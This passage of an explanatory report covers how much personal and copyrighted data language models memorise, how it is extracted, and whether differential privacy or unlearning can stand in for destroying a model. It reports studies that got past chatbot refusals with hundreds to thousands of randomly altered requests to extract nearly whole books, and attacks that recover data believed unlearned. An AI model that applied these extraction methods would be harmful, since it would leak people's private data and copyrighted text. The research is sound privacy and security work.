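The FTC relies largely on companies to report that they have complied. After the World Privacy Forum commented on the settlement with Everalbum (now Paravision), the agency promised in May 2021 to publish the company's compliance report, with confidential business information removed. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* welcomed this as an advance in transparency. But the report the company submitted is its own account, and the public version is redacted.

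The FTC can investigate compliance as well as read companies' reports. Under the OkCupid order, for example, it can demand documents, interview willing employees and pose as a customer, and the companies must submit their compliance reports under penalty of perjury. These terms make lying riskier, but they are less useful for finding an honest mistake, such as a forgotten checkpoint in an old storage account, because investigators would have to know it existed.

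Outsiders have even less evidence, because they cannot inspect a file that a company says it has destroyed, and testing the company's new model may not show whether it descends from the old one. In Clarifai's case, The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or in derived models.

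## How much training data models memorise and how much can be extracted

The first two views differ on a question of fact. Hamburg's data protection authority holds that training leaves general patterns and removes references to individuals, while the EDPB expects some models to retain personal data that people could extract. Researchers have tested many models, and their results range from almost nothing to nearly a whole novel. Much of the variation comes from which text they looked for and how they counted.

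### The standard test

Researchers usually take a passage of 100 tokens known to be in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 English words), called the prefix, and have it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common method both in research and in developers' own reports on new models.

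The tester has to supply half of the passage, so the method is better at showing what a model has memorised than what a stranger could extract. It also suits only models that continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot tends to reply to half a sentence instead of finishing it, so the test can miss a passage it has memorised.

The earliest large attack, in 2021, did not use a matching prefix. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, then used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to come from its training data. They recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some with people's names and addresses. In 2023, Carlini and other colleagues found that larger models reproduce more training text, and that models also reproduce more when the text is repeated more often or the prefix is longer. The same year, Milad Nasr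 and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from several models and found a way around the training that makes ChatGPT behave like a chatbot. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trace later work back to these studies.

Nasr's team did not know what OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens between its output and a large collection of text that had probably been in the training data.

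### Repeated attempts

The standard test gives a yes or no result after one attempt, but an attacker can keep asking. A chatbot normally picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce many different answers.

The standard test, which always picks the most probable token, can overstate or understate how often a model reproduces a passage when tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90% at every position in a 50-token passage. The test reproduces the passage every time, but random picking does so only about once in 194 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Now suppose the model is almost certain of 49 tokens, but at one position gives the right token 45% and a wrong one 55%. The test fails every time, although random picking reproduces the passage in nearly half of all attempts.

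Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed a probabilistic measure that avoids this problem. If a model produces a passage with probability q in one attempt, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*).

If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 attempts. If the passage comes out once in a million attempts, a 95% chance takes about three million.

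Anyone who has the weights can calculate q by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. An outsider using a chatbot usually cannot see those probabilities and has to estimate q by sampling thousands of answers.

### Comparison with text outside the training data

Neither measure distinguishes memorised text from text the model guessed well. In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed correcting for this by running the same test on unseen text and making the comparison described earlier.

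One experiment tested memorisation in OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. The model had to continue a 50-token prefix from each passage for either 10 or 50 tokens.

| Length of the continuation | Exact matches for text in the training data | Rate attributable to guessing |
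|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens could be guesses, but guessing explains almost none at 50 tokens. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data. Correcting for guessing changes the standard test's results fairly little, but it substantially weakens the findings of studies that count short matches without a comparison.

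The correction can also reveal memorisation that the standard test misses. In the graded version, the researchers calculate the probability of each training passage and count how many of N comparison passages are at least as probable. If k are, the result is (k + 1)/(N + 1), and a small value means that guessing is an unlikely explanation. With 5,000 comparison passages, the smallest possible value is about 0.02%. At a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, the researchers estimated that the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations, more than three times the share that the standard test found.

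They also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for download in 2024. They compared each book in the training data with a later book by the same author. They first had to clean the later books of text that the model may have been trained on. The one paired with *The Hunger Games*, for example, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. A passage in the earlier book then had to be more probable than any passage left in the later one.

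By this measure, the model had memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). The share was lower for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, at 31.3%, and there was effectively no evidence that the model had memorised the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The same weights can therefore retain most of one document and almost nothing of another, which a single percentage for the whole model would not show.

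The passages only had to exceed extremely low probability thresholds, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of obtaining a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable" for text that passes the comparison and that an attacker could almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if a few tokens may differ.

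So most of what this model memorised of the book can't be extracted by repeated sampling. This is more reassuring for a company that only answers queries than for one that publishes its weights, because people who have the weights can use more efficient methods. In earlier work on the same model, some of the same researchers extracted almost the entire first *Harry Potter* book by starting from a short opening and using a search that keeps several promising continuations at once.

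### Email addresses and phone numbers

A ten-digit phone number can be good evidence of memorisation, even though it is much shorter than 50 tokens, because it is hard to guess. Someone picking the digits at random has one chance in ten billion of getting them all right. Email addresses are much easier to guess, especially within a company that builds them from first names and surnames.

In the Enron study described earlier, Makhlouf and colleagues checked their results against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers they had found in the models' training data. With one set of prompts, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the Enron data. An earlier study had reported 245 addresses from the same model without such a check.

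The largest model, GPT-J-6B, did much worse. The 374 genuine addresses mentioned earlier, which it produced from 5,000 blank email headers, are an average over three runs and made up about one in thirteen of the 4,963 strings that looked like addresses. Supplying the first twelve words of real training emails instead raised the number only to 413, so an attacker needed almost no inside knowledge to extract addresses. Real text helped more with phone numbers, raising the average from 76 to 180.

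The study did not include a comparison with Enron addresses that were missing from the training data. Some of the 374 may be correct guesses that combine a common first name, a common surname and the company's domain. The researchers acknowledge this but count those addresses anyway, because they belong to real people even if the model guessed them. The figure probably somewhat overstates what the weights retain from the Enron emails, but it understates the total amount the model leaks, since the researchers checked only those emails.

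In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested whether models still leak memorised personal data when the prompt is translated. They collected English web pages containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven models the 200 tokens preceding each item, in the original English and in French, German, Italian and Spanish translations. They counted an item as leaked only if the model produced it exactly.

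From the English text, GPT-J-6B produced 15.5% of the email addresses, 11.3% of the handles and 16.5% of the phone numbers. The translations worked less well, but they still worked:

| Model | Email addresses, English text | Email addresses, French translation | Phone numbers, English text | Phone numbers, French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, trained mostly on English | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
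| Llama 3.2 3B, multilingual | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multilingual | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

The researchers searched the web for a sample of 200 translations of each kind and found no copies, so the models had probably not learned from the translations themselves. A company that screens requests only in the language of its training data could therefore miss some leaks.

Exact wording mattered more than language. The models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses when the researchers paraphrased the English text, and about a tenth as many when they paraphrased it in another language. The 15.5% therefore applies to an attacker who already has the exact page with the address cut off. Someone who knows only roughly what the page was about would extract far less.

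Guessing may explain part of the transfer between languages. When given Italian translations, Llama 3.2 3B produced 91% as many Twitter handles as it did with the English originals, but only 27% as many phone numbers. Handles often resemble their owners' names, which stay the same in translation, but nothing in a translated page helps a model guess a phone number. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Llama and Qwen models were trained on the original pages, so the case for memorisation depends on how hard the outputs are to guess. The phone numbers are more convincing evidence than the handles because a model is very unlikely to guess hundreds of them.

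### Repetition, size and context

Makhlouf and colleagues pooled their 63 runs across seven models and grouped the Enron addresses and phone numbers by how often each occurred in the training data.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
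| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The risk of extraction barely changes over the first few repetitions and then rises steeply. Addresses that occurred 14 times or more made up a fifth of all addresses but 83% of those recovered. The 1.4% recovery rate for phone numbers that occurred once may include some guesses, since numbers at one office often share their first digits.

Model size has a similarly strong effect. Four of the models belong to the Pythia family and share the same training data, in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. With blank headers, the smallest, with 70 million weights, produced one genuine address per run on average. The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights produced 6, 88 and 263 respectively. Larger models also invented a smaller share of their addresses.

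The context an attacker supplies in the prompt helps extract some kinds of personal data more than others. Supplying real training text more than doubled the number of phone numbers extracted from GPT-J-6B but made little difference for email addresses, perhaps because a blank header already resembles the start of a training email.

Text that occurs only once in the training data can sometimes be extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first half of each of 1,000 passages that occurred exactly once in its training data. They generated 20 continuations for each passage and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With their best settings, 50.7% of the chosen continuations matched the original word for word. More elaborate ways of choosing a continuation helped only slightly.

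That is far higher than the 0.2% for email addresses that occurred once. The passages come from a benchmark built for an extraction contest, so they are not a random sample of text that occurs once. The attacker also starts with half of each passage. A 100-token passage can be unique even if most of its text appears elsewhere, as with a standard contract in which only the parties' names change. The result shows that checking for exact duplicates is not enough to rule out extraction, but it does not show that a model will reveal half of all unique records.

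Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data than left-to-right models in comparable tests, although the diffusion models reproduced more training text as the number of rounds increased.

### Books from commercial chatbots

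Most of these measurements come from GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, which date from 2021 to 2023. Researchers favour these models because their training data is public, so anyone can check whether an address the model produced was in that data. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, and their chatbots refuse some requests and filter some answers, so it was unclear whether the results applied to the products people use.

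Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. They tried to extract thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. For each book, they gave the model a short piece of the opening and asked it to continue. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text.

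Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. They counted only passages that matched the book nearly word for word for at least 100 words. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book extracted |
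|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model and report the best single run, so the table does not rank the four models for safety. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but they extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in copyright.

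The researchers told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot. In December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

These results show that commercial models of 2025 had memorised long texts and that refusals did not reliably prevent extraction. They provide little evidence about whether a model would memorise a customer's phone number, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and thousands of quotations. Nor can the study be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would come across memorised text by accident.

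The 374 addresses extracted from GPT-J-6B show that a language model can leak contact details to someone who knows almost nothing, but they cannot be used to estimate the leak rate of a current chatbot. Newer commercial models are much larger than GPT-J-6B, which should increase memorisation, but their developers may remove repeated text more thoroughly, which should reduce it.

### Average capacity and rare records

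In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could store at most, and trained small models on sequences of random tokens to find out. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

The researchers measured storage in bits. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. If the trained model assigns the sequence a probability p, then −log₂ p is the number of bits needed to specify it given the model, and the model has stored the rest. For example, if 200 bits are missing, the model has stored 504. As they added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

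By that estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. Spread evenly, the capacity comes to 0.002 bits per token. A random ten-digit phone number contains 33 bits, but the model could still store some numbers if it used its capacity unevenly.

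But training does not spread the capacity evenly across the data. The same 29 billion bits could hold about 870 million phone numbers, so even a thousandth of that capacity could hold numbers for 870,000 people. The average would be the same whether the model stored a trace of everything or stored a few records completely and the rest not at all. The Enron figures are much closer to the second pattern, since the extracted addresses were mostly ones that appeared many times in the training data.

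Language models also differ in how many bits they can memorise per weight, so the 3.6 figure does not apply to all of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of models, trained to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) derives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. The models in Morris's capacity experiments had at most 20 million weights, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion weights is an extrapolation. The conclusion about rare records still holds, because even at 0.8 bits per weight a model of that size would have room for about 190 million phone numbers.

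Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With a large enough dataset, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had not trained on. The researchers concluded that all successful extraction in that setting came from generalisation. This is the best experimental support for Hamburg's position, because it suggests that a model trained on enough varied text, with no repeats, mostly learns patterns.

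Cooper and colleagues object that the supposedly new passages may have had near-copies in the training data, which would make the comparison look more even than it was. They add that failing to extract text with one method does not rule out memorisation that another method could detect. Real datasets are also rarely so clean. Morris's result indicates what careful removal of duplicates might achieve on average, but does not show that any particular model has achieved it for every person.

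The same study found that membership inference also gets harder as the dataset grows. The researchers derived a formula to predict how well a simple attack would do, and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Where the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), the attack scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 on the largest model. For datasets as large as those behind current language models, the formula predicts that the attack would do no better than guessing on a typical record. In some smaller experiments, however, the attack scored 0.97 even though the researchers could not extract any passages. So even when an extraction test fails, an attacker may still be able to tell whose records a developer used.

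### Fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning lacks most of the conditions that make a model unlikely to memorise a typical web page. The dataset is small and private, its records often share a layout, and the training program usually goes through it several times. Fine-tuning also comes last, so there is little later training to overwrite the details.

Many companies fine-tune models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Companies can share the adapter on its own as a separate file. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters can store about 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. It estimates that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights and can store at least 10 megabytes.

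Ten megabytes is tiny compared with the model but large compared with a private dataset. In pretraining, the average was 0.002 bits per token. But if the lender fine-tunes on 5,000 customer files, 10 megabytes allows 2,000 bytes per customer, enough for more than 400 phone numbers, so limited capacity does not protect the lender's customers.

Tan and colleagues then tested how much of a secret an adapter actually stores. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 questions and answers, and hid random eight-digit identifiers among the answers. The training program went through the dataset three times. An identifier contains 26.4 bits, so the chance of guessing one is about one in 90 million. The bits that the adapter has not stored determine the chance that remains:

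| Times the identifier was in the dataset | Average bits stored, out of 26.4 | Approximate chance of producing it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

When a typical identifier appears four times in the training data, an attacker who knows which question to ask has a 63% chance of seeing it within about 180 attempts. In the Enron data, four or five copies of an address made almost no difference. The two studies used different models and methods, so they are only roughly comparable, but a lender should not assume that its data is safe just because each account number occurs only a few times.

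The training method made an even bigger difference. These results are for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make a given answer more probable. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it produces a correct answer itself. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never produced one to reward. It did store some details of ordinary arithmetic examples, about a third as much as supervised fine-tuning, because the model often produced those answers by itself.

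The lender in the earlier example uses supervised fine-tuning, with customers' emails paired with good employees' replies. Tan and colleagues trained only on the answers, as many developers do. With this approach, an account number that the employee repeats in the reply is probably more exposed than one that appears only in the customer's email, though they did not test this.

Their experiments used invented data and models of up to 1.5 billion weights. They also measured what an adapter stores, which can be more than a particular attacker could extract. They cite 2025 and 2026 studies in which LoRA memorised less than adjusting all the weights did, but caution that such results depend on the attack and that stronger attacks keep appearing.

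Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, tested extraction on text closer to real records. They took 10,000 sentences from a collection of medical text in English, French, Italian and Spanish and used 80% of them to fine-tune a small model for each language. They then prompted the models with the opening words of a passage. Given five words, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 different pieces of training text, the French model about 1,200, the Spanish model more than 6,000 and the Italian model more than 8,000. Given 25 words, the Italian model reproduced more than 13,000.

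The researchers attribute the differences to the structure of the languages, but this is hard to establish because each language had a different starting model. The counts also include near-exact matches, and the researchers did not compare them with sentences outside the dataset, so some matches may be common medical phrases. The counts still suggest that small fine-tuned models can reproduce a lot of their training text from very short prompts.

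Mishra and colleagues also trained ten text classifiers per language on different parts of the data, and compared those that had trained on a given text with those that hadn't. This is a practical way to make the earlier comparison with and without one person's records. The difference was close to zero for most texts, but 5% to 8% of the English and Italian texts showed measurable memorisation. Membership inference on the classifiers was right 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

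None of these experiments used a company's real customer files. A lender can measure its own model better than outsiders can, because it has the weights, the training data and an evaluation set of similar customers whose records it held back from training. It can calculate the probability that the model assigns to each customer's real account number in both sets. If the account numbers from the training data get clearly higher probabilities, the model has memorised some of them, and the probabilities show roughly how many attempts an attacker would need.

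## Whether private training or unlearning can replace destroying a model

A lender that finds customers' account numbers in its model may have alternatives to deleting it. It can train a new model in a way that keeps individual details out, or try to remove the details from the existing one. If either method works reliably, the weights no longer reveal anyone's data, so the second view gives no reason to destroy the model. Neither method would meet the third view's requirements, because they do not depend on what the weights contain.

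### Removing identifiers and duplicates before training

The simplest precaution is to run a program over the training data that finds names, phone numbers and account numbers and replaces them with placeholders. A model cannot memorise a number that it never processed. But such programs miss some identifiers, and the remaining text may still identify someone.

Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, studied indirect identifiers in hospital discharge summaries and legal texts. They count a word as an indirect identifier if it occurs in only one person's documents. If "vertebra" appears only in one patient's notes, a model that produces the word may reveal that her notes were in the training data. They found that replacing direct identifiers did not stop models from memorising indirect ones, and that the identifiers repeated most often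 leaked most.

One remedy applies to models that learn by filling in blanks. It leaves identifying words in the text as context but never blanks them out, so the model never has to predict them. In the reported tests, privacy improved with little loss of usefulness. A lender whose model predicts every next word would need a different version of the method, which those tests did not cover.

Removing duplicates should also help a great deal. In the Enron tests described earlier, most of the recovered addresses had occurred many times, and those that occurred once were hardly ever recovered. If removing repeats lowered the recovery rate of the common addresses to the same level, most of the leak would disappear. This estimate comes from comparing different addresses, not from a before-and-after experiment. Deleting duplicate documents would not remove these repeats, because one person's address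 can appear in the headers of fifty different emails, so the lender would need to count how often each personal detail occurs, as well as each document.

Google's Gemma models show the limits of filtering. For Gemma 2, Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data and tried to reduce word-for-word repetition. Its researchers still detected memorisation in every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way, although the rate fell with each generation.

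Removing records can also expose other people. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the 10% of records most exposed to membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Some previously safe records became exposed, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left. A lender that deletes its most unusual records therefore has to test the new model from the beginning.

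### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a limit on the comparison introduced earlier, between A(D), a model trained on the dataset D, and A(D′), one trained on the same data without a particular record. Because training involves random choices, the limit applies to probabilities. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ,

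and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the less the record can matter. With δ at zero, including the record can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely if ε = 0.1, and at most 7.4 times as likely if ε = 2.

The same factors limit what an observer can learn. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the lender did or did not use a customer's record, so the odds are 1 to 1. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, they can rise to about 7.4 to 1, which is a confidence of about 88%. With ε = 0.1, confidence can rise only to about 52%. Someone who starts at 1% confidence can reach about 7% with ε = 2.

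The guarantee behind the 88% limit gives much stronger protection against extraction. In the earlier phone number example, a model trained without the customer's record had about one chance in ten million of producing the last seven digits. If ε = 2 and her number is in only one record, training on that record can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in ten million, plus δ.

The second parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails, possibly completely. Suppose a lender with 5,000 customers chose a δ of one in a thousand. A program that published each customer's file with a probability of one in a thousand would satisfy the definition, yet it would publish five files on average. So δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

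The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a customer wrote 20 emails and the lender protects each email with ε = 0.1, the limit for all 20 together is ε = 2, so an observer's confidence can rise to 88% instead of 52%. The lender can avoid this by treating everything from one customer as a single unit, but the model loses more accuracy. Even then, other people's data can expose her. For example, her phone number may be in her husband's file, which the lender would count as a separate unit.

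Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a maximum value for ε. They report NIST's loose starting points: ε = 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. They add that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that the higher ones do not always protect people meaningfully. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation do not mention differential privacy.

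### How noisy training works

The usual method changes ordinary training in four steps:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples and calculates separately how each one would change the weights.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. This is called clipping, and it limits how much an unusual example can contribute.
3. It adds up the clipped changes, adds random noise in proportion to the fixed size, and updates the weights.
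4. It keeps a running total of the privacy cost, because every update reveals a little more. The developer chooses the amount of noise so that the total stays within the intended ε and δ.

Patterns shared by many examples push the weights in the same direction, so they survive the noise added during private training. A phone number in one example adds only one small push, which the noise largely hides. Large batches help because they spread the same amount of noise over more examples. A lender with 5,000 customers is at a disadvantage because each customer is hidden among far fewer people.

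### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), calls it the largest model with downloadable weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of text. In each update, the noise added for each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the most any one sequence could contribute.

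VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user would be better where a developer knows which data belongs to whom, as a lender does.

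The headline figure overstates the protection for a person whose details appear in several sequences. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. Two copies of a sequence raise the limit to ε = 4, which would let an observer's confidence rise from 50% to 98%. Seven copies raise it to ε = 14, which would allow almost any increase in confidence.

These are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be much lower. The team ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, and the model completed none of them, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed.

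The model is much less capable than Google's ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The trivia score fell most, which is expected because many trivia answers appear in few documents. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still listed the same one-billion-weight model and guarantee in July 2026. The team has since worked on adapting models privately, and Sinha (2026) presented this work to engineers in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

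Private fine-tuning is more relevant to the lender, because it can start from a capable model and add noise only while training on its own customers' data. This does nothing for people in the original model's training data. It may also make the model less truthful, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found. They fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given topics, and checked the individual claims. On AI products that did not exist when the original model was trained, these were the results:

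| Fine-tuning | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% |

The model learned nothing measurable about these topics from private fine-tuning with ε = 8. Where it lacked a fact, it wrote something false rather than leaving a gap. The researchers attribute this to noise that spreads probability over more possible next words. They scored most claims with another language model, which often disagreed with human judges, but the humans also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. A lender that uses such a model to draft letters should therefore put account details from its database in the prompt rather than rely on the weights for them.

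### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning produces a model that was never trained on the data to be removed. The direct method is to delete the records and train a new model. The lender still has to destroy the old model, but the new one replaces it, so the lender keeps a working product.

Retraining is quick for a small formula or a fine-tuned adapter, but retraining a large model from scratch after every erasure request would be unaffordable.

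*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method called SISA, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. When a customer asks the developer to erase her data, it retrains only the model trained on her shard. The developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves the model after each stage, so retraining can start from the last save before her data was added.

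More shards make each deletion quicker but leave each model less training data. In small experiments in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 cut the time to retrain a classifier of film reviews from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6%. A language model would probably lose more accuracy, because if the lender split 5,000 customers into 200 shards, each model would train on data from 25 people. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the method is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training systems and much more storage.

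Retraining works when a developer can afford it. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that had learned facts about invented people. After 40 passes through the data, the model revealed 49.4% of the private facts in the test. A model retrained without those facts revealed almost none and answered other questions about as well as the first model.

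Even retraining a model without people's data fails to protect them if somebody has kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) combined the old and new models' predictions to work out what the developer had removed. Suppose the old model gives the next token "Smith" a probability of 20% and "the" 40%, while the new one gives them 5% and 50%. The old model alone would pick "the". But removing the data made "Smith" four times less likely, so "Smith" probably came from that data. With one of their settings, the attack scores each token by squaring the old probability and dividing by the new one. "Smith" scores 0.8 and "the" 0.32, so the attack picks "Smith".

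One benchmark tested how many of the removed passages could be completed exactly from their first halves. For a small model, the old version completed 10.1%, the retrained version completed 0.4%, and the two used together completed 22.4%. For a larger model, the old version alone completed 38.4% and the two together completed 43.8%. The lender therefore has to destroy the old checkpoints as well. If it has published the old weights, retraining may help an attacker who downloaded them.

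### Editing the model instead

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of retraining the model from scratch. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Developers usually also train the model on other text to preserve its skills. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted text.

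Removing more of the data tends to damage the rest of the model. In the speech experiment, 20 passes of gradient ascent reduced leakage to 5.4% and left the model with 61.1% accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep. Ten more passes reduced leakage to 0.7%, but accuracy fell to 48.9%.

A low leakage rate can also be misleading. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of these details. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, so the removal looked complete.

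The researchers then looked at the probabilities behind the answers and picked the letter or digit with the lowest probability at each position in a postcode. This recovered up to 97% of the postcode characters. Unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, which made them easy to find. The same method recovered nothing from a model retrained without the data.

The model trained to say "I don't know" failed under an even simpler attack, giving nearly all the birth years correctly when the researchers restricted its output to plausible years. A third method resisted the attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. The postcode tests covered only five people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The attacks need access to the model's probabilities, which anyone who steals or downloads the weights has.

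*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) helps explain these results. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Unlearning barely changed the first two-thirds of them and mostly affected the last layers, which turn the model's internal representation into words. The information was probably still in the model, even though the model no longer output it.

Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a Google test of whether an edited model's outputs are closer to those of a model retrained without the data than to those of the original. One of four approximate methods passed. None passed a stricter test for any difference from a retrained model, but that test also rejected models that had been retrained. Ribero used simplified versions of the methods, and Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, notes that Google has not yet validated its test on large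 language models.

### Whether removed data comes back

Companies often keep training a model or compress it after they have edited it. Either can undo the edit.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took a model trained on facts about 200 fictitious authors and removed the facts about ten of them. They then trained it a little further on harmless data and asked it for the ten authors' names. Training on other facts about the same authors brought back few names, and in one case none. Training on questions in the same form about different authors, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei?", brought back many more.

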